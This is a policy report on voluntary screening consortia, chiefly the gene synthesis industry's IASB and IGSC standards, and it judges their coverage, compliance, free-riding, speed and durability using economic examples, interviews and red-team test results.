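# The track record of voluntary industry screening consortia, from gene synthesis to frontier AI

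## What voluntary screening consortia do and how their record can be judged

A voluntary screening consortium is a group of competing firms that agree, without a legal duty, to check orders, customers, products or releases against a common standard. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, for example, make synthetic DNA to order and compare each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens before shipping it. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and internet platforms have set up similar arrangements. Those among companies developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are a looser fit. In each case the firms promised more than the law then required, and people outside the industry faced most of the hazard.

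This report calls a scheme voluntary if no law obliges firms to join, even where customers or campaigners push them hard to do so. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, uses the word in the same way. This definition doesn't specify how much a scheme does. *The Privatization of Regulation* (Priest, 1997–98) lists the tasks of a complete regulatory system: writing rules, publicising them, monitoring conduct, acting on breaches, settling disputes, imposing sanctions and reviewing the results. Private bodies can do nearly all of this, although only the state can impose criminal penalties.

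Many codes of conduct include only the first two items. Firms sign a statement of principles and apply it as they see fit. Members of a screening consortium also check buyers, products or pieces of content. But a consortium can screen its customers closely without checking its own members.

In a government-run voluntary programme, a public agency writes the terms and recruits the firms. In 1991, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of seventeen toxic chemicals under its 33/50 programme, which Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* (2008) describes in detail. Licensing, by contrast, is compulsory, because a firm without a licence may not trade. Licensing can also make joining an industry scheme compulsory in practice. Some governments make membership of such a scheme a condition of a financial firm's operating licence, according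 to the OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015).

### Why rivals cooperate

An accident at one firm can lower the value of its rivals, even careful ones. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this effect in the American chemical industry by comparing other chemical firms' share prices with their expected values over the five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, and it became negligible once the industry had launched a joint safety programme. These results are good evidence that the firms shared a reputation, but much weaker evidence that plants became safer. Investors may just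 have found the companies' explanations more reassuring, which is roughly the mechanism Barnett and King favour.

Nuclear operators drew the same lesson from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The founding chairman of the institute they set up in response said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) traces the problem to poor information. If outsiders could tell careful firms from careless ones, a careful firm could be rewarded for its own conduct and would have little need of a consortium. Outsiders mostly cannot tell, so they blame the whole industry or its largest and most visible company.

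The other motive is regulatory threat, firms' belief that government will impose rules if the voluntary scheme fails. Running their own scheme lets them shape the standard and may cost them less. Some evidence suggests that the threat changes what firms do as well as what they promise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the likelihood of new law, and found that firms cut toxic releases as membership rose. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, found a similar pattern after scoring 161 voluntary schemes on uptake, ambition and achievement. Among schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 per cent did at least moderately well on every measure for which there was information, compared with 8 per cent of the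 rest. The charity campaigns for environmental law, and its comparison groups the threat with other policies, so the gap is weak evidence for the effect of the threat alone.

A consortium that signs up its whole industry may also remove much of the threat of regulation that made firms join. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined.

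### Why cooperation fails: an invented example

A free-rider is a firm that benefits from others' precautions without paying for its own. Suppose ten firms handle the same number of orders, and screening costs 10 per order. Each screened order yields 15 of benefit in avoided accidents and public trust, which the ten firms share equally, so the firm that paid 10 gets back 1.5.

If all ten firms screen, each collects ten shares of 1.5, or 15, and pays 10, for a gain of 5 per order. If one firm stops while the other nine continue, it collects nine shares, or 13.5, and pays nothing. Its gain rises by 8.5, so it does better by stopping unless stopping costs it more than that. The difference is the same however many others screen, because a firm that stops always saves 10 and gives up 1.5.

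| Firms that screen | Gain per order to a firm that screens | Gain per order to a firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 5 | – |

Seven is the smallest group whose members do better than they would if nobody screened. A consortium of seven might last if each member believed that its own exit would end the scheme, since staying would then be worth 0.5 and leaving would be worth nothing. The result also changes if firms are unequal, because a firm that captured more than two thirds of the benefit would get back more than its 10 and would screen without any agreement. Lenox similarly suggests that large chemical companies had more of their industry's shared reputation to lose, and so stayed in its programme while others made little effort.

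Otherwise something else has to make up the missing 8.5. The threat of expulsion can't do so in the example, because an expelled firm loses nothing: it receives the 13.5 whether or not it belongs. Expulsion works as a penalty only if members get something outsiders cannot have, such as a trusted badge or access to a shared database, that is worth more than 8.5 per order.

An insurer could impose the cost by charging firms that do not screen at least 8.5 more per order, but it would have to know which firms screen. Barnett and King recount that after Bhopal, some underwriters avoided anything connected with chemicals, however safe the particular operation. Such a blanket reaction gives firms no reason to take more care.

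Customers can be more discriminating. If the firm earns 34 per order before screening costs, losing a quarter of its orders would cost it an average of 8.5 for each order it used to fill. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* identifies the key control in practice as large buyers who insist that suppliers comply. Potoski and Prakash give the example of American car makers, which require their suppliers to adopt an international environmental management standard. But some buyers may find screening slow or intrusive and prefer the firm that has dropped it.

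The less likely a firm is to be caught, the larger the fine must be to deter it. If inspectors examine one order in twenty, the fine for each unscreened order they find must exceed 170 to outweigh a gain of 8.5 on every order. A consortium will struggle to levy such a fine itself. Lenox notes that American competition law bars firms from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its costs, that fines by a trade association would probably attract the same suspicion, and that a member facing punishment can resign.

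Members of the scheme can also free-ride. Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme without checks to attract firms that want its good name more than its standards. Suppose the badge brings in extra business worth 4 per order. An honest recruit pays 10 to screen and gets back 1.5 plus the 4, so it loses 4.5, while a firm that takes the badge and skips the screening gains 4. The badge therefore appeals most to firms that don't screen. Statistical work on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme supports this pattern. A good name cannot be relied on to reform such members either. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with poor records of legal compliance were less likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves.

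### Five yardsticks

Coverage is the share of an industry inside a scheme. It can be measured by volume or by number of firms, and the two figures can differ widely. About 10,000 companies were eligible for the EPA's 33/50 programme. According to Coglianese and Nash, the first 600 the agency approached produced about 66 per cent of the releases it wanted to cut. If only those 600 had joined, coverage would have been about two thirds by volume but 6 per cent by number of firms.

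Which figure matters depends on the hazard. Pollution adds up, so a programme that covers the biggest polluters covers most of the pollution. With deliberate misuse, a buyer turned away by one firm can try another. If nine firms with 98 per cent of the market screen every order and the tenth does not, a determined buyer needs only to find the tenth. Market share then measures how much ordinary trade is screened, but overstates how hard screening is to avoid.

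High coverage is also easier to get when a scheme requires little. A company could join 33/50 by sending a short letter promising to cut any one of the chemicals by any amount, and about 1,300 did. A later EPA programme, Performance Track, required a 22-page application and an independently assessed management system, and had 548 member facilities in 2008. A third, Project XL, offered exemptions from particular regulations in return for superior environmental performance. Its early applicants spent an average of about $350,000, and it produced just over fifty agreements in seven years.

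Compliance is how far members do what they have promised. The EPA sent every 33/50 participant a certificate but did not try to find out whether individual companies kept their promises. Members' own reports are the most common evidence of compliance and the weakest. A third-party audit, done by someone who is neither the member nor a rival, is better. Screening can also be checked with a red-team test, an authorised trial in which testers pose as misusers to see whether the safeguards work. The share of all orders screened is coverage multiplied by compliance, so if members hold 80 per cent of the market and screen half their orders, 40 per cent of orders are screened. Even perfect compliance achieves little if the promise is weak. Of the schemes whose targets the RSPB could assess for ambition, 78 per cent scored poorly.

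The test for free-riding is what firms outside the consortium did. They may have done nothing, undercut members on price or taken customers whom members refused. Some may have been just as careful as members. Lenox calls these careful non-members "loners", and because they exist, the number of non-members can't be used as the number of free-riders.

Speed is measured by comparing how long firms took to put a working check in place with how long the law took to require one. Self-regulation's supposed advantage in speed is a large part of the case for it. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky (1998), then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, expected self-regulation to matter more as the economy outgrew government regulation. But voluntary arrangements are not always quick; Project XL agreements took 26 months on average. And where a scheme has made legislation less urgent, part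 of its lead may come from having delayed the law.

A scheme is durable if its standard, and its members' adherence to that standard, outlast the scare, the funding or the few committed firms that started it. A scheme can continue in name after its standard has weakened or its members have stopped following it. Potoski and Prakash point out that reputations are slow to change, so sponsors can build a good reputation on strict standards and then quietly relax them.

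### Judging a scheme against rare disasters

Most of these consortia exist to prevent very rare events, so a scheme can look successful just because nothing happened. Suppose the chance of a disaster without screening is 1 per cent a year. The chance of no disaster in ten years is then about 90 per cent with a scheme that achieves nothing and 95 per cent with one that halves the risk, so a decade without a disaster is weak evidence that a scheme works.

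The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure even when the harm occurs every year and companies report it. Releases of the chemicals covered by the 33/50 programme fell by 55 per cent between 1988 and 1995. Coglianese and Nash report that 28 per cent of the reduction credited to the programme came before it began, and that about a fifth of the total came from a single solvent that an international treaty was phasing out. One statistical study found that the programme had substantially cut releases in the chemical industry. Another, which excluded the chemicals under treaty control, found no reduction in most industries and an increase in the chemical industry. The companies that joined may also have been those already inclined to improve.

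Barnett and King warn against a related shortcut, which is to think of a problem an institution might solve and conclude that it does. They instead compared conditions before and after the institution appeared, using events common enough to count, so they left Bhopal out of the analysis and worked from the smaller accidents. For screening, the equivalents are near misses, audit findings and the proportion of red-team orders that get through. These can be used to detect failures in a check, but not to estimate how many real attackers it would have met.

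## The first gene synthesis consortia and their rival standards, 2006 to 2010

A scientist can buy a gene by entering its sequence on the website of a provider, a company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA to order, and paying by credit card. The provider builds the DNA from chemical ingredients, checks it, copies it in bacteria and sends it by express mail. *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 account of the early screening schemes in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that about 50 companies, mostly in the United States, Germany and China, made gene-length DNA. Other companies sold only oligonucleotides, short single strands that a laboratory can join into longer pieces.

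Two purchases of synthetic DNA caused alarm. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from oligonucleotides ordered commercially. In June 2006, a Guardian journalist used an invented company name to buy a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, for delivery to a London house. The journalist had taken scientific advice on keeping the fragment harmless, but the story revealed that many providers screened only some of their orders or none, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

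A few providers were already screening orders. Blue Heron Biotechnology, in Washington state, began by checking who its customers were. After the 2001 anthrax letters, it also used software to look for sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. When the software found a close match, an employee assessed the sequence and the buyer. By 2010 the company had flagged many orders but found no customer who meant harm. Because such customers are so rare, that record is weak evidence that screening deterred anyone.

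### A consortium without staff

In the summer of 2006 Blue Heron and six other providers founded the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. They wanted both to prevent misuse and to influence the law. Congress had made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime in 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and had defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the strain in the vaccine. Providers worried that they might help someone commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order.

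Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, gives the Guardian story much more of the credit. The reporters had also approached the head of iGEM, a student biology competition, who later said he would have told the FBI about them if he had known how. Oye argues that a report to the FBI would have robbed the story of its punchline and left the industry without its motive to act. He probably overstates the article's effect, because Blue Heron had already been screening sequences for years, and scientists and providers had discussed industry-wide screening at a conference in Berkeley the month before the story.

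The consortium worked with the FBI on a channel for providers to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007. The consortium then gradually became inactive because it had relied on volunteers. Accounts of its decline mention no scandal or cheating, but members can free-ride on the work of running a consortium as well as on screening.

Three of the consortium's seven founders, Blue Heron, Geneart and Integrated DNA Technologies, later helped start its more durable successor, and the new group kept the link with the FBI. Terrill (2010), a lawyer at Integrated DNA Technologies, told a US presidential commission on bioethics that each company in the new group knew whom to call at the FBI, though none had yet needed to.

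### The standards contest of 2009

Five German companies outside the first consortium founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. At a workshop in Munich a year later, they agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code of conduct. The draft largely described what careful providers already did. Software compared each order with GenBank, the US government's public library of DNA sequences, and a human expert assessed the closest match. If the match was worrying, the provider investigated the customer before filling the order.

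Expert review was the expensive part of screening, and Epstein and colleagues note that the falling price of synthetic DNA left little margin to pay for it. In the summer of 2009 the two largest providers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, proposed replacing it with software that would compare each order with a regularly updated list of dangerous sequences. This would be faster and cheaper because nobody would have to work out what a near match did, but a hazard missing from the list could pass unnoticed. Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who had helped to write the IASB code, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a Nature News story excerpted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Keeping genes out of terrorists’ hands*.

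The proposal met strong resistance because many providers already screened more thoroughly, and by September the two firms had backed off. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the race to the bottom did not happen because screening cost little compared with a provider's other expenses, so dropping it brought no real price advantage. If so, the temptation to stop was much weaker than in the invented example above. But DNA2.0 and Geneart evidently thought the saving on human experts was worth a public quarrel. Pressure from buyers may have mattered as much. The drug company AstraZeneca, for example, already required its DNA suppliers to follow screening guidelines.

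The two firms gave up the cheaper method but still did not join the IASB. Their private meetings with other large providers led to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Terrill dates its formation to September 2009 and traces the idea to an FBI conference in San Francisco that all five founding companies attended.

On 3 November the IASB met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to finish its code. Geneart and Blue Heron were among the companies represented. Lok reported the next day, in *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, that both companies said they were still assessing the code and that their own practice differed little from it. If Terrill's date is right, they already belonged to a rival group. On 19 November the two companies, along with DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, announced the IGSC and its Harmonized Screening Protocol.

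They objected to the IASB code because it left key technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. By then the argument was more about who would control the standard than about how to screen. The closed process was also quicker. According to Terrill's dates, five firms agreed on a protocol in under three months, while the IASB had taken nineteen months to get from its Munich workshop to a finished code. But the five firms had been able to read the IASB's draft since 2008.

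The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* gives the founders' own estimate that they held about 80 per cent of world gene synthesis capacity. They made up about a tenth of the companies in the industry. Progress Educational Trust's *First synthetic biology code of conduct launched* lists seven signatories to the IASB code, so the two standards together covered at most about a quarter of the companies. Most of the leading Chinese suppliers had endorsed neither standard, so a determined buyer could still order from a company outside both.

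### How the two standards compared

Both standards combined a check of the sequence with customer screening, which means checking who a buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order.

| Step | IASB code of conduct | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence check | Provider checks every gene order for any link to a pathogen | Provider checks every gene order, and the proteins it could produce, against a shared database of regulated pathogens and at least one public databank |
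| Human review | A molecular biologist or similar expert assesses each match | An expert assesses each match, then accepts the order, asks for further customer checks or rejects it |
| Customer screening | Customer must be a registered business or recognised academic institution, and must show a benevolent research purpose if the risk is confirmed | Provider collects contact details and compares names with official lists; for regulated pathogens it also verifies the customer independently and asks about the intended use |
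| Refusal | Provider must decline if the customer fails these checks | Provider reserves the right to refuse any order |
| Reporting | Guidance on helping law enforcement | Provider reserves the right to notify the authorities |
| Records | At least eight years | At least eight years |

The eight years matched the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of biological agents in the United States.

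Accounts of the IGSC's rules on refusal differ. According to Issues in Science and Technology, members had to reject any order for a complete virus or working toxin on the US list of select agents, the 82 pathogens and toxins that American law then controlled most tightly. They also had to refuse suspicious customers and report them. The consortium's announcement and Terrill's testimony mention only a right to refuse and report. The difference matters for compliance because an auditor can fault a firm for not refusing or reporting only if the rules required it to.

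Issues in Science and Technology calls the two standards "remarkably similar", but the IASB code may have been broader. It required an expert to review any order associated with a pathogen, whereas Epstein and colleagues say that the IGSC limited its follow-up checks on customers to agents already regulated in the United States or the European Union. This fits Terrill's evidence that the IGSC compiled its database from official sources and did not add sequences on its own initiative. The IASB was also building VIREP, a shared database of what particular pathogen genes do, where one company's screeners could record their findings so that others would not have to repeat the research.

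The groups differed most in how they were run. Any firm could help draft the IASB code. The IGSC's founders wrote their protocol in private and invited companies with "significant business in gene synthesis" to join. Only members would decide on changes to it, and smaller providers feared that nobody would consider their interests. The protocol's five components were sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, order refusal and reporting, and compliance with existing law, and none of them provided for inspections of members.

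### What became of the IASB's seal

The IASB planned to check the firms that adopted its code. Those that complied would receive a seal of approval for their websites and advertising, and the association would certify them every year and hear complaints against them. It was also considering red-team tests with fake orders for pathogen sequences, which would have helped protect the seal against adverse selection.

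These plans probably never became a working scheme. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) reported that a certificate was under development, and in spring 2010 the test orders were still an idea. Oye found the IASB still active in 2012, maintaining screening software and databases with the German company Entelechon in the lead, but mentioned neither a seal nor test orders. One paper's omission is not proof, but an association with certified members or good test results would have had good reason to publicise them.

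The founding of the IGSC may have undermined the seal, because a customer could hardly treat a missing seal as a warning when the firms with most of the world's capacity did not carry one. The IASB had also doubted from the start that an industry body could do this work alone. The report of its 2008 Munich workshop, cited in *Synthetic biology, security and governance* (Lentzos, 2012), described setting and enforcing standards as ultimately a task for government.

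### Why Washington chose voluntary guidance

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, recommended that the US government develop common screening standards and require gene synthesis providers to follow them. The board also wanted to tie federal research funding to the use of compliant providers. But the interagency working group that the White House convened in June 2007 decided to write voluntary guidance and test it for a few years.

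Officials feared that binding rules would hinder legitimate research and disadvantage American providers against foreign ones. They also expected the technology to change faster than they could amend a regulation. Voluntary guidance, moreover, needed no new enforcement body. One of the main difficulties, as the advisory board had conceded, was that scientists did not agree on how to identify a dangerous sequence or how best to screen for it.

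The draft appeared on 27 November 2009, eight days after the IGSC's announcement. It applied to double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long (Federal Register, 2009). Providers would check the customer for red flags, such as a post office box in place of a street address, and then run a test called Best Match. An order would need follow-up if any stretch of 200 base pairs resembled a select agent's sequence more closely than any other sequence in GenBank. For foreign orders, the test also covered pathogens and toxins under export control.

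The draft left out oligonucleotides. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, explains that recreating a pathogen from oligonucleotides is harder and that screening such a large, fast trade would be a heavy burden. The draft would have covered neither of the purchases that had caused the alarm, because the poliovirus team had used oligonucleotides and the Guardian's fragment was too short.

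Scientists and company representatives who discussed the draft at a workshop in Washington in January 2010 complained that Best Match was weaker than either industry standard because it ignored dangerous organisms that were not on the official lists. One was the SARS virus, which officials had kept off the select agent list to avoid impeding research. Others were newly discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses. In July 2009 Blue Heron had examined an order for 30 per cent of the genome of one such virus, Lujo, before deciding that the buyer, a Japanese government laboratory, was legitimate.

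One participant explained that a voluntary minimum could lower the standard for everyone, because companies that had argued for fast, cheap screening would adopt Best Match with the government's approval and their competitors would have to follow. DNA2.0 and Geneart had lost much the same argument for fast, cheap screening only months earlier. The case for using the official lists was that a researcher could lawfully obtain an unlisted organism without special permission, so it was odd to restrict its DNA. The draft also left companies free to screen for more.

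The U.S. government issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, on 12 October 2010. It made only some of the changes the critics wanted. It now recommended screening double-stranded orders of any length, although the aim was still to detect dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more, and it kept Best Match and the official lists. Officials replied that nobody could yet define objectively which other sequences were dangerous. A National Academies study published that August had found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. The guidance was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants. In September, Terrill had suggested on the IGSC's behalf that governments might make proper screening a condition of spending public money on synthetic genes.

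Some in the industry thought the resulting guidance fell below the standard they had already accepted. The IGSC's written rules remained stricter, and its next protocol, in 2017, still covered more than select agents and kept human review. Providers' actual practice is harder to establish. After speaking to senior managers and attending a closed industry and government meeting in Heidelberg, Oye concluded in 2012 that firms in both groups appeared to follow the guidance. The managers said that screening was cheap and turned away few customers, and that they feared lawsuits and regulation if they ignored the guidance. They could also blame the government when a customer complained of delay. But a company that had relaxed its screening to the official minimum would also have been following the guidance, so Oye's finding cannot settle whether the critics were right.

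## Coverage and compliance in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium since 2009

The IGSC began with five members and now has 36, according to Berman (2026) in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It has revised its protocol twice, in 2017 and 2024. But its reported share of the industry has stayed at about 80 per cent, which is both the founders' 2009 estimate of their combined share and Berman's figure for the 36 members.

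### The 80 per cent figure

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's founding announcement estimated the five companies' share of capacity, meaning how much DNA they could make, but gave no source or method. A day later, European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) described this as an 80 per cent share of the market. The trade magazine GEN reported that the five produced 80 per cent of all synthesised genes. These measures differ because a provider with idle machines has a larger share of capacity than of sales, and one that sells long, expensive genes has a larger share of sales than of orders.

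Later writers drew further unsupported conclusions from the figure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* that the consortium "has come to include" roughly 80 per cent of the industry, which implies that its share had grown to that level. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, inferred that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. That would follow only if members screened every order, non-members screened none and a share of the market equalled a share of orders. Stewart wrote in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that a majority of companies were members, which is wrong on any available count.

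Other papers were more careful about the 80 per cent figure. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, attributed it to the IGSC itself, which then had 23 members, and added that the true percentage of synthetic DNA that is screened is unknown. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says only that members have the majority of world capacity.

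The 80 per cent figure has probably persisted because people kept repeating the founders' estimate. The share may have stayed near that level if new members happened to replace the business that older ones lost to outsiders, but that would be quite a coincidence in an industry that has changed so much. Mulligan, the founder of Blue Heron, put the market at $20 million to $30 million a year in his slides *Commercial Gene Synthesis*, and called it highly fragmented, with 50 or more companies. Berman cites a forecast of about $10.6 billion a year by 2030, perhaps on a wider definition.

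The IGSC's coverage is very different when measured by number of companies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, with a third in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. If all 36 IGSC members were among them, they would make up 18 per cent. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, gave a membership of 40, from ten countries, which would raise the share to 20 per cent. The higher membership figure may be the better one, since Diggans chairs the consortium.

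Both percentages are probably too high, because the IGSC also admits organisations that IFP would not count, such as makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA. *Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) reports responses from fourteen members, six of which did not make genes from scratch. If that proportion held for all 36 members, about 21 would belong in the count of 200, or roughly a tenth of firms, about the same as the founders' share in 2009. This is only a rough guide, because fourteen willing respondents are a poor sample.

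Even if the 80 per cent figure is right and most ordinary trade passes through companies that have promised to screen, a refused buyer could still approach at least 160 other sellers, on these figures. Neither number measures screening itself, because some companies outside the consortium screen carefully and some members may not.

### What members must do and what they get

A company that earns more than $5 million a year from gene synthesis can join the IGSC as a voting member. Smaller companies, non-profit organisations and academic institutions can join without a vote. In BioSpace's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*, the consortium announced the admission of the Chinese company BGI and of its first academic member, a DNA foundry at the University of Edinburgh. Small providers, which feared in 2009 that the large ones would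 set the rules without them, can now attend the meetings but still cannot vote.

Applicants must show that they can screen. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) describes an extensive induction in which the applicant runs a set of test sequences through its software. Many voluntary schemes require less, and the test should keep out a company that wants to benefit from the IGSC's reputation but has no working system. But EBRC found that the consortium never requires a second test, so a member could change its software, or stop paying people to review the matches, and remain in good standing.

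Diggans and Leproust, who both worked for the member company Twist Bioscience, wrote that each company builds its own screening system and keeps the details private, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the system is good enough. An update can also reopen a gap that engineers had already closed. They recommended regular red-team tests by a sophisticated outsider, and Twist had commissioned one and shared the results with other members. When Kane and Parker studied the industry four years later, the IGSC still required only the entry test.

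Some of the delay has a technical cause. An IGSC working group has developed a prototype set of test sequences for measuring screening accuracy, and *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that definitions of risk are ambiguous. Without agreement on which sequences a system should flag, it is difficult to grade a company fairly. The same disagreement troubled American officials in 2010. This disagreement doesn't explain the absence of simpler audits, such as checking whether staff reviewed the orders their software flagged.

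The consortium also has no formal way to hold members to account. Berman thinks they comply because of peer pressure and concern for their reputations, which matter most to large companies.

In return, members can use a shared database of regulated pathogens, which saves them from compiling their own. They meet every month to exchange news and worrying experiences. A member that receives a seriously concerning order is supposed to alert the rest, so that a buyer it refuses cannot simply go to another member. Kane and Parker found that new companies especially valued the advice, and that all four of the new companies they heard from had joined before they finished designing their screening.

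A company expelled from the IGSC could still follow its published protocol, but would lose access to the database and the alerts. The database is less valuable than it was because companies can now get free screening software elsewhere. This improves coverage by making screening cheaper for non-members, but it also means that members have less to lose if they are expelled for breaking their promises.

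### What providers said in interviews

In autumn 2023 Kane and Parker contacted 56 DNA providers and related organisations. Eighteen took part: fourteen IGSC members, the IGSC itself and three non-members. Of the other 38, fifteen declined, four declined but supplied some information, thirteen never replied, and six stopped responding while arranging to take part.

The participants described similar processes, though no two companies seemed to screen in exactly the same way. They verified the buyer's identity, compared the order with known sequences of concern and had a person review any match. At the time, the IGSC protocol called for screening sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. Six members kept to that limit and the others also screened shorter sequences, so several did more than the protocol required. All but one respondent stored data for at least the eight years the protocol specified.

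Reporting to the police was much weaker. In 2010 Terrill said that each company in the consortium knew whom to call at the FBI. In 2023, only seven of the respondents knew that they could report an order to the FBI, and only four of those were certain that company policy called for it. Five of the six respondents with headquarters outside the United States had no defined contact in any other country. The IGSC does not require members to use its own channel for suspicious orders, and only one mentioned it without prompting. Many companies said they had never had anything to report, which is probably true, but it also means they had never tested the arrangements.

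Fewer than half of the respondents evaluated their own screening. Seven did so regularly or at random, most often by running a batch of known sequences of concern through the system. Some of the others said that staff would notice mistakes when reviewing flagged orders. Kane and Parker point out that these reviewers see only the orders the software flags, so they can correct false alarms but can't catch dangerous orders it misses.

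The response bias is a more serious limitation than the small numbers. The three non-members worked in related trades, such as copying existing DNA, rather than making genes from scratch, and thought the IGSC's protocol did not apply to them. Two followed no screening rules. So the study includes no gene synthesis company from outside the consortium, although most are outside it. Firms with poor screening had good reason to decline, and those that took part were describing their own conduct. Kane and Parker accept that practice across the industry is probably less rigorous than their results suggest, "perhaps much less rigorous". The interviews are good evidence that practice varied even among willing members, but they can't show whether members screened better than other gene synthesis companies.

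### What test orders showed

Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of 38 providers had shipped DNA in response to an MIT team's test orders. An IFP essay calls the team's method "hotly debated" but says that several unpublished studies, which involved industry and government, support the broad conclusion that screening is inadequate. People who work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects to improve screening, wrote the essay. They collaborated on one of the studies and reviewed the evidence from two more. They say the studies are unpublished partly because the details would expose particular weaknesses. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that outsiders cannot check the results.

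Esvelt stressed that the companies had acted legally. A provider might fill a test order because it does no screening, because its software fails to recognise the sequence, or because it recognises the sequence and decides that the rules allow the sale. In the last case, it may have complied with a weak standard. A count of shipments doesn't show which of these happened, so 36 out of 38 is better evidence about the whole system of voluntary screening than about the honesty of individual firms.

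The count also combines members and non-members. Only two of the 38 providers did not ship, so if the 38 included more than two IGSC members, at least one member must have shipped. Berman concludes from red-team tests that not all members screen consistently. This shows that membership doesn't guarantee consistent screening, but not that membership makes no difference. Showing that would require separate failure rates for members and non-members, adjusted for their size and resources.

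Software faults have been easier to fix than gaps in participation. Microsoft researchers and the IGSC's chair were among those who investigated a weakness in screening tools that came to light in autumn 2023. By the time their results appeared in October 2025, patches that fixed most of the problem were available. These patches protect only the customers of companies that use the software and install the update.

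The industry has begun to consider more regular testing. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a project to test providers' whole process from outside, find those that need help and identify large differences between companies. Repeated tests could cover what the IGSC's entry test leaves out, especially if the same companies took part each time.

### Who pays for screening

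In 2010 screening seemed cheap compared with a provider's other expenses. Diggans and Leproust explain that its cost is relatively fixed, so it has since made up more of the final price as DNA has become cheaper. Screening software produces many false alarms, and a company generally needs someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics to interpret them. Customers also expect fast delivery. Diggans and Leproust conclude that the economics strongly discouraged providers with thin margins or few orders from screening, even with the IGSC's help.

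Sequence checks have since become much cheaper. NTI helped develop the Common Mechanism, a free tool that any provider can use, and there are other free programs. IFP argues that in 2026 no provider can credibly say it cannot afford to screen sequences. Customer screening costs more because it still takes a lot of human time.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026), written at a Geneva non-profit that designs screening forms, describes why customer screening is difficult. According to the paper, the IGSC's current protocol requires providers to check every customer's identity. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider must also establish that the customer belongs to a genuine institution and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Customers asked to describe that use often write only "research purposes".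 A customer's name may match one on a sanctions list that belongs to someone else. Researchers at well-established universities in parts of Africa often use personal email addresses, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving such work. Providers also worry that customers will take offence at being asked to prove that they are legitimate.

One study cited by IFP put the cost of these checks at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. For a customer who places a single order, the manual check would therefore cost 7 to 20 per cent of the order's price, and the assisted check 0.6 to 1.7 per cent. The share is lower for regular customers, because the provider does not have to verify their identity again for each order. With AI assistance, a provider would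 save little by not screening, though a difficult case could still take hours and delay the order.

Even a small cost can deter a company that sees no return. IFP notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so providers think the risk is slight. If a disaster did happen, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to its maker. Almost all the benefit of screening goes to others, as in the hypothetical example of ten firms.

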